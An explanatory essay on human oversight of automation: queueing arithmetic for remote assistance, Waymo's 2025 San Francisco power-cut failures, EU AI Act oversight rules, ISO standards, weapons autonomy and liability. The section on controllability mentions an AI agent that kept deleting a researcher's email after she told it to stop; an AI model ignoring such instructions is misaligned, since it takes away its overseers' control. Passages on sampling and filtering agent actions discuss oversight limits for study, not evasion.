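With two workers on a routine day, vehicles would wait about four and a half minutes on average because requests sometimes overlap. A third worker cuts the average wait to about 27 seconds, and a fourth cuts it to about five seconds. A sensible manager might therefore employ four workers, more than twice as many as the average workload would keep busy.

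During the disruption, the company needs more than 40 workers because requests still bunch together. Its four workers can answer only two requests a minute. Once the queue has built up, each vehicle gets help about every 50 minutes, drives for three minutes and stops again, so about 94 of the 100 vehicles are stopped at any moment. Doubling the staff to eight would still leave 88 stopped.

Four workers are enough on a routine day because the vehicles get into difficulty independently, so they usually need help at different times. A larger fleet benefits even more from this. At the same routine request rate, 3,000 vehicles would keep 50 people busy, and about 60 workers could answer within a second or two. Each worker would then cover 50 vehicles instead of 25. But in a disruption the larger fleet would need 1,200 people, so its 60 workers would meet only 5% of the need, compared with 10%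 for the small fleet. Staffing that looks efficient on routine days leaves less cover for a problem that affects many vehicles at once, and this shortfall does not appear in records of those days.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

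In a timeline filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count of stops includes those in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of slow replies. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

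*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a less reassuring account. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

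Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. This makes sense because a car with no passengers still has to get through junctions with no working traffic lights before it can park. SFMTA warns that its staff were too busy to record everything and that it cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the same hotline during an emergency without getting an effective response.

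#### What changed afterwards

Waymo can now mark an area as without power so that cars there request confirmation less often. An internal alert also notifies staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing covered in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

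Reducing the number of requests would probably help more than hiring. If the vehicles in the example sent a tenth as many requests during the disruption, four workers would be busy on average, and six workers could answer in under 20 seconds. But the remote check presumably existed because the cars were sometimes wrong. Removing it is safe only if staff rarely needed to correct the cars, and Waymo keeps its figures on remote interventions confidential.

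California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions apply from 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles out. The rules partly carry out a state law that predates the power cut, so they were not simply a reaction to it.

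Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The shared cause this time was congestion, so better handling of dark signals would not have helped much. A company that fixes each shared cause only after it occurs will remain unprepared for new ones.

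### Published supervision ratios

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 vehicles per worker. But this ratio counts every vehicle, including those parked or charging, and every worker on duty, including specialists who deal with crashes. The workers answer requests and do not watch particular cars. The ratio is also out of date, since Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 by October.

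The number of rides per worker-hour is more informative. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 for each hour that a worker was on duty. Even if those workers were always busy, they would have averaged less than two minutes per ride. The cars were therefore doing nearly all the driving without help, but this ratio doesn't show how often they requested it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on remote assistance at seven American companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The companies may have a legitimate commercial reason to keep this secret, but without that figure, nobody outside them can calculate a true fan-out, and a city cannot estimate how many cars might need help at once.

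Chinese regulators were much stricter. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, they long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule. This ratio is not directly comparable with Waymo's figure, because it is a regulatory requirement for a given number of vehicles, while Waymo's figure is the size of a shared pool of advisers. In the illustrative fleet, one worker for every three vehicles would come close to covering the disruption, but would require 20 times as many staff as the average routine workload does.

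### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Suppose a programmer gives an AI agent a task that takes it an hour, then spends 15 minutes reviewing the result. Fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. If a newer agent finishes the same task in 15 minutes but review still takes 15 minutes, fan-out falls to 2. Unlike a better driverless car, which needs help less often, a faster agent needs review sooner. In both cases the programmer can review only four tasks an hour, so extra agents only add to the work waiting for review.

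If agents' output doubled every six months and review hours stayed the same, people who could read all of it at the start could read only a sixteenth after two years. Some people, like the Anthropic staff who built tools to monitor their agents, are already near the limit of how much they can read.

Overload is also harder to notice with agents than with cars, because people complain when a car waiting for a reply blocks a street. An agent that waits for a reply delays its user, who may start approving requests by reflex. If the agent does not have to wait, it keeps working, and its unread work accumulates without inconveniencing anyone.

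Hundreds of agents may run on the same model, so a bad update or a misleading instruction in a shared document can cause the same mistake in all of them. If each mistake goes to a different reviewer, every reviewer may assume it is isolated. Grouping similar cases would let one person find the common cause and prevent more of these mistakes.

### Coping with too many requests

#### Safe defaults

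If a machine can stay safe without a reply, its supervisor does not have to answer by a deadline. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck's safety should not be affected if its remote staff fail to answer. The truck would carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo told the senator in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before a worker replies. At dark junctions, however, the cars evidently waited for the reply. This shows why designers have to test a default on the whole fleet, since one taxi stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens stopped on the same evening can hold up ambulances.

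#### Priority rules

If the four workers in the example answered requests in order, each vehicle would wait about 45 minutes during the disruption. If they took urgent requests first, and urgent requests were rare, each urgent request would wait about half a minute for a worker to become free. Prioritizing requests costs almost nothing compared with hiring more workers, but it helps only if the company can tell which requests are urgent.

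A stuck robotaxi's own situation may not show whether staff should free it first. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free a particular car before the rest could move. Staff who handle each car separately will struggle to identify that car. They need a map of the whole jam, and they should move a car up the queue when the police or fire services report it.

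#### Reserve staff and smaller fleets

Reserve staff are most useful when trouble builds slowly, as it did in San Francisco. But they need training and regular practice, and few companies would pay for ten times their usual workforce to cover a rare event.

A company can also reduce the number of machines in service. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or make fewer vehicles available. In the example, four workers could support only ten vehicles during the disruption, so the company would have to withdraw the other 90 while they could still return without help.

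Hurrying the existing staff is a poor substitute for adding more. Senator Markey's report cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The report doesn't establish that the worker was rushed, but the incident undermines the companies' assurance that their cars reject unsafe advice. Extra mistakes made in haste could therefore affect how the cars drive.

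### Sampling instead of full review

When people cannot check everything, they can check a random sample. In the earlier example, an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions. Suppose the reviewer has time to check 500 of them and recognises 70% of the harmful ones in that sample.

| Harmful actions among the 10,000 | Chance that the reviewer finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 30% |
| 100 | About 97% |

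Sampling is therefore likely to reveal a common fault, such as one caused by a bad update, but it often misses rare harms. It also usually happens after the action, so it suits mistakes that people can reverse. If about 80 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's estimate would suggest, the reviewer could check all of those beforehand and spend the remaining time on a random sample of 420 others.

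Organisations can sample the supervisors' work too. Tesla told the senator that it audits randomly selected requests for help to see whether its remote operators took the correct action. Operators who make a mistake because they lack knowledge get extra coaching before they return to work.

### When a machine chooses what the person sees

Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of directing a supervisor's attention, using the example of a security guard with many cameras. The screen can show each camera's feed in turn, which takes no effort from the guard, but the guard may miss a quick intruder. The guard can choose from an overview of all the cameras, which takes longer as their number grows. Or software can choose the camera that has recorded the most movement.

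Automatic selection saves the most effort if the software measures the right thing. Software that selects cameras by motion may keep showing a guard trees waving in the car park during a windstorm while an intruder enters elsewhere. Software that ranks robots by lack of progress will keep presenting one with a broken wheel, which the operator should probably abandon. Bad selection can be worse than showing every camera in turn. Operators can also take longer to understand each case when it is selected automatically, because they do not know why it was selected.

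AI agents already work with filters of this kind. The filter in the earlier example refers 400 of the 10,000 actions to a reviewer and lets the other 9,600 proceed. The reviewer has real authority over the 400. They may also have the formal right to stop any of the others, but they cannot stop an action they never see, so the machine in effect makes the final decision on 96% of the actions.

Whoever sets the filter's rules can still exercise human authority over all 10,000 actions, like an engineer who chooses a protective relay's settings, provided they understand what the filter lets through and accept responsibility for it. The organisation should name this person and should not blame the reviewer for harms among the 9,600.

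It is difficult to find out which harmful actions the filter lets through. If an auditor checks a random 300 of the 9,600 actions it passed and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1%, or 96 actions. Planting known harmful actions in the filter's input tests it more directly, but only for kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. A second filter built on a different model may catch some of what the first one misses, and a person can look at the cases where the two disagree. The reviewer should also be able to open any case, including those the filter passed.

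Complaints from the people affected can reveal harms that every filter has missed, but people need a way to complain that still works when the system fails. At the city hearing on the San Francisco power cut, Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests that slowed its replies to the cars also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

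## What law requires and who answers for failures

California now requires robotaxi companies to answer a first responder's call within 30 seconds. Most laws on human oversight are less specific. They require that a capable person be able to intervene, but leave companies to work out how many people this takes and what those people need to see. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

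### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, credit decisions and policing, and AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, gas or water. The rules on human oversight mostly bind the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties.

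The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, has five paragraphs:

1. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
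4. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".
5. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm it.

The five abilities in the fourth paragraph cover most of what earlier research found people struggle with.

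| What the overseer must be able to do | Why it may be hard |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Attention fades when almost nothing goes wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | In flight simulations, training about the bias did not reduce missed events |
| Interpret the output correctly | The machine's own explanation may persuade without informing |
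| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Employers may penalise people who do |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Some systems have no safe state within quick reach |

For those systems, a stop button that merely cuts the power would not satisfy the last requirement.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" matter for systems that act too fast for a person to override, such as the controller that cuts off a district. The article also mentions deciding not to use a system and reversing its output, so human control before and after the cut might be enough to comply. This reading is plausible, but no court has considered it.

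The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems. A false match can also do the most harm when these agencies use them.

#### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

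This comes close to the principle that nobody should hold authority they are unable to use. "Support" could reasonably include enough time and colleagues, so a hospital that gave one nurse 500 alerts an hour might break the rule even if the nurse were well trained. But neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, a maximum number of machines per person or a share of errors an overseer must catch. A regulator would have to argue each case from the word "effectively". Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

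### When the rules apply

No provider or deployer has to comply with either article yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules:

- They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts.

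The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Models already on the market get even more time. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products already in use, but it also rewards providers for rushing a model to market in November 2027 and then leaving it unchanged, which is a poor incentive for safety software that needs regular improvement.

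The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the change mainly affects other staff.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk regime does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which fall under other laws, and the amendment moved industrial machinery into the same category. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules, and the existing aviation authorities keep their powers. That seems sensible, since a regulator that knows what happened on Flight 447 is better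 placed to decide what a pilot needs to see than one that oversees AI across many fields.

### What the technical standards add

Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, but engineers need more detail than that. ISO/IEC (2024), the joint committee of two international standards bodies, supplies some of it in TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

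- It can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, so that its state changes.

The Airbus on Flight 447 did badly on the first condition because its screens did not show that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The AI agent failed the second condition because it kept deleting a researcher's email after she told it to stop.

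TS 8200 defines a transfer of control as a handover of "control points", the switches, functions or signal receivers through which someone can act on the system. One controller releases them and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The new controller need not use them immediately. It is useful to separate the handover from the first action, because researchers who measure takeover time by the first turn of the steering wheel confuse the two.

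ISO/IEC also counts uncertain states as unsafe. If nobody can tell whether a robot's arm has stopped, designers have to assume it is still moving. Transferring control also takes time and energy and causes disruption, and designers should estimate these effects beforehand.

However, the specification allows the controller to be a person or another machine, so a system could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it. The document calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Controllability is not sufficient, because good oversight also requires a supervisor who is paying attention.

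#### Safety functions that do not use AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses how to keep equipment safe when engineers cannot fully verify the AI in it. It classifies AI components by how much they can affect safety and whether engineers have methods to show that they are reliable enough. The effect on safety ranges from making automatic decisions inside a safety function to running in a sealed environment where the component can affect nothing.

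TR 5469 acknowledges that for one class of AI, no suitable set of methods was known at publication, unless the component is isolated from the safety function. The report considers deep learning models likely to fall either into this class or into the one above, where existing standards need supplementing. A manufacturer can let AI run the equipment and put the protection elsewhere. The report describes three such arrangements: a monitor with a simpler backup, as in the Simplex architecture; a supervisory function that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits; and several different models whose outputs the system votes on or combines.

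The report also warns that if the envelope's limits are too tight, the AI ends up behaving like the limiter, and the company has paid for an expensive system that does the same job as a simple rule. Fixed limits on commands also work poorly for a moving system, so its limits have to depend on where it could end up, as in the Simplex switching condition.

Neither document has ever been law, and TR 5469 describes options without requiring any of them. ISO/IEC still listed TS 8200 in its first edition in July 2026, and TR 5469 was still current in August. TS 22440 is planned as the successor to TR 5469. DIN, the German standards body, describes its first part as setting requirements for AI in safety functions and for non-AI functions that protect AI systems. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard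 for industry to adopt. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

### The objection that oversight rules demand the impossible

Standards can ensure that the overseer has a good screen and a working switch, but not that the overseer notices errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that most oversight rules depend on an ability people do not have.

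Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He thinks all three fail:

- An agency can escape a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on each one.
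- Officials with real discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. They reject good advice and accept bad advice.
- Policies that ask for meaningful involvement expect reviewers to understand the algorithm, feel free to disagree with it and avoid relying on it too much. Research on automation bias suggests that people rarely manage this.

Green's second criticism is that requiring human review can make an unreliable algorithm look acceptable without protecting the public from it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing partly because they remained free to disagree with it. Vendors can then say that the official who made the final decision is responsible, and Green expects frontline staff to be blamed for faults they had little chance of spotting.

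#### The alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Suppose a welfare office wants software to flag fraud and says that caseworkers will catch its mistakes. It would have to test that claim, perhaps by giving caseworkers 200 files with 40 planted errors. If they caught eight, the office could still argue for the software, but only on the basis that caseworkers correct one error in five. Most existing rules would let the office simply promise that a person will check.

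#### How well the criticism holds up

The research since then mostly supports the first part. Anthropic's test of people supervising a programming agent and the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues both cast doubt on how much a human reviewer adds. These studies cover short tasks outside government, so they don't show how a judge or a social worker behaves over a career. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him making the simpler point that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. An agency could fix that by spending more, but automation bias would remain.

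Some evidence also supports human oversight. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial did better with AI than without it. Oversight seems to work when people have expertise and information of their own, and a rule requiring evidence that it works would allow those cases.

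The AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, data quality and risk management, in addition to the human oversight required by Article 14. A provider therefore cannot lawfully sell a bad system just because somebody watches it, which is a fair answer to the charge that oversight replaces quality control. But the oversight itself may still be worthless, since nothing in Article 14 requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

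The proposal has weaknesses too. Elected councils may approve a harmful system because it is cheap or popular, and they may know less about algorithms than the agency does. Private companies have no electorate to approve their systems. Removing an ineffective reviewer can also take away a wrongly accused person's only chance to appeal, even if most appeals fail.

The evidence requirement looks more valuable than the public vote, and regulators could adopt it without the rest. Utah's agreement on AI prescriptions already goes partway, since a public office approved the limits before any patient used the system. Adding a test of whether the supervising physicians notice wrong prescriptions would cost little.

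### Human judgment and human control of weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

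"Judgment" is broader than "control". A commander exercises judgment by deciding to launch a weapon into an area where only enemy radars are operating, even if the weapon then picks its own target and nobody can recall it. American diplomats have argued that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon, and that direct control can make some weapons less accurate. The campaign for meaningful human control began partly in response to such loose wording.

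The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get input from the operator. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, and it exempts some operator-supervised defensive systems from them.

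The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter, binding rules in 2021.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal | Article 36 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate judgment over the use of force | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | A person starts every attack |
| Limits on the weapon | Must act within the commander's intended time and area | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situation | Enough information about the target and its surroundings |
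| What it would ban | No category of weapon outright | Unpredictable weapons, and those that target people | Weapons that attack without human control of each attack |
| Legal force | Department policy | A new treaty | A new treaty |

The Red Cross proposal avoids some of the dispute over "control" by limiting what a weapon can attack, where, and for how long. People exercise most of their control by setting these limits. A weapon that can attack only military vehicles, within five kilometres, for 20 minutes, leaves fewer opportunities for a terrible mistake than one that searches for targets across a province for a week.

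#### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's group of governmental experts works by consensus, so one government can block a result. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, and train its operators. Later drafts by the chair combined the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

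The group adopted a consensus report on human judgement and control on 4 September 2026. In November, the treaty's Review Conference decided to continue the work but left open whether the outcome would be legally binding. The delegates therefore agreed on less than their shared wording suggests. "Context-appropriate" lets each government assess its own context, and governments that prefer judgement can support the phrase alongside those that insist on control.

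#### Whether to make a rule binding

Supporters of a treaty argue that a voluntary standard is weakest when states need it. If an army fears that its enemy will remove the human from the decision, it has a reason to do so first, because a person slows the weapon down. A shared ban could ease that pressure. A treaty would also give courts, manufacturers and allied forces the same standard to follow. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN resolution to advance work on the issue, and three voted against.

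Opponents reply that the laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever the weapon. Autonomy is also easy to hide, they argue. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a line of code that controls whether they wait for an operator. States that comply could then be at a disadvantage against states that cheat. Opponents add that a machine that hits its target more accurately than a frightened soldier might save lives.

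Judging by the ban on anti-personnel landmines, a binding rule on autonomous weapons would probably change behaviour in peacetime but come under heavy strain in a war. Most states joined the landmine ban, though the United States, Russia and China did not, and the trade in mines largely collapsed. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia.

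Binding limits seem most justified for weapons that target people, and for the area and duration of an attack. Observers can sometimes check compliance with these limits afterward from where the weapon went and what it hit. A requirement for "meaningful" approval is much harder to verify, because a log can record that an operator pressed a button but not whether the operator considered the decision.

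#### American and Chinese statements

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is a political statement with no means of verification, but either government can cite it to the other.

The commitment covers the decision but not the systems that inform it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning may have little choice but to trust the software that produced it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly treated a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm, partly because it showed only a few and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Human control of a nuclear decision depends on someone having that kind of independent evidence.

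A less solid statement came after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that China did say in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording is broader than Bessent's but does not mention weapons. Bessent's word "involved" is also weak, since it covers an operator who approves strikes by reflex.

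### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an oversight arrangement fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the machine. She compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

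Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators' mistakes even though misleading instruments had contributed to them. This pattern differs from the responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame, because someone receives blame that belongs largely to others.

The idea applies to a case only if most of the blame fell on the operator, the operator had little real control, and people with more control escaped blame. The Tempe crash fits only partly. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by watching the road, so she was not just a scapegoat.

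#### The Tesla verdict in Florida

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered the same question. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that could steer and control speed but required the driver's supervision. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

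Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep drivers attentive and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee accepted that he was at fault, but testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

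In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

| Part of the award | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | 129.0 |
| McGee's 67% share | 86.4 |
| Tesla's 33% share | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | 200.0 |
| Total for Tesla to pay | 242.6 |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

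The case does not fit Elish's description well. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but he had real control, since he could have looked up or taken his foot off the accelerator. The jury also held Tesla partly responsible. The jurors seem to have accepted that a driver can be careless and that a company can make such carelessness more likely. This explains automation complacency better than blaming one party for everything.

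The Florida verdict is also only one outcome, and many disputes settle before trial. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in other crashes that plaintiffs had blamed on Autopilot. The Florida case was unusually stark because of the phone, the speed and the death of a bystander.

### Does liability reward a token human?

If a human supervisor takes part of the blame, a company may profit from having one even when the supervisor prevents nothing. Let *p* be the chance of an accident without a supervisor, *q* the chance with one, *L* the compensation and *s* the share that the company pays when it can blame the supervisor. Ignoring wages, the company saves money by keeping the supervisor if:

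*q* × *s* × *L* < *p* × *L*

With Tesla's 33% share, a carmaker could in principle save money with a design that needs a supervising driver, as long as it crashed less than about three times as often as one that drove itself. Paying the supervisor would normally reduce that saving, but a car owner supervises for free.

Punitive damages can remove the advantage. In the Florida case, Tesla had to pay almost twice the full compensation, so the driver's 67% share saved it nothing overall. But the expected cost per case would reach the full $129 million only if juries awarded an extra $200 million in more than 43% of such cases. Punitive damages are rarer than that, though bad publicity and recalls also cost money.

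The incentive is different when the supervisor is an employee. Employers usually have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, so hiring a supervisor shifts little of the financial liability. But the employee can absorb criminal guilt and public anger, as the safety driver in Tempe did, and a company may find that useful even if it pays all the damages.

None of this proves that firms employ human supervisors mainly to take the blame. Waymo and Uber had safety reasons to employ them, and regulators often require it. A firm's intentions are also hard to establish, because the same supervisor can prevent some accidents and be convenient to blame for others. It is more useful to change the rules so that a company gains nothing from a supervisor who can't prevent accidents.

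Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and makes a company answerable for the driving. The protection continues for a period after the car signals the person to take over. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A bystander harmed by a defective car could therefore claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which would have to pursue the driver for a share. Strict moral answerability would give the victim an explanation but would not settle who pays.

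Rules of this kind can go too far, because if drivers never answered for anything, some would pay even less attention to systems that still need them. The division of liability should depend on what the person could have done, which an investigator can test by running the same emergency in a simulator with and without a typical supervisor. If the accident rate is the same either way, the supervisor was not a safeguard, and the company should not be able to reduce its liability by citing the supervisor's presence.
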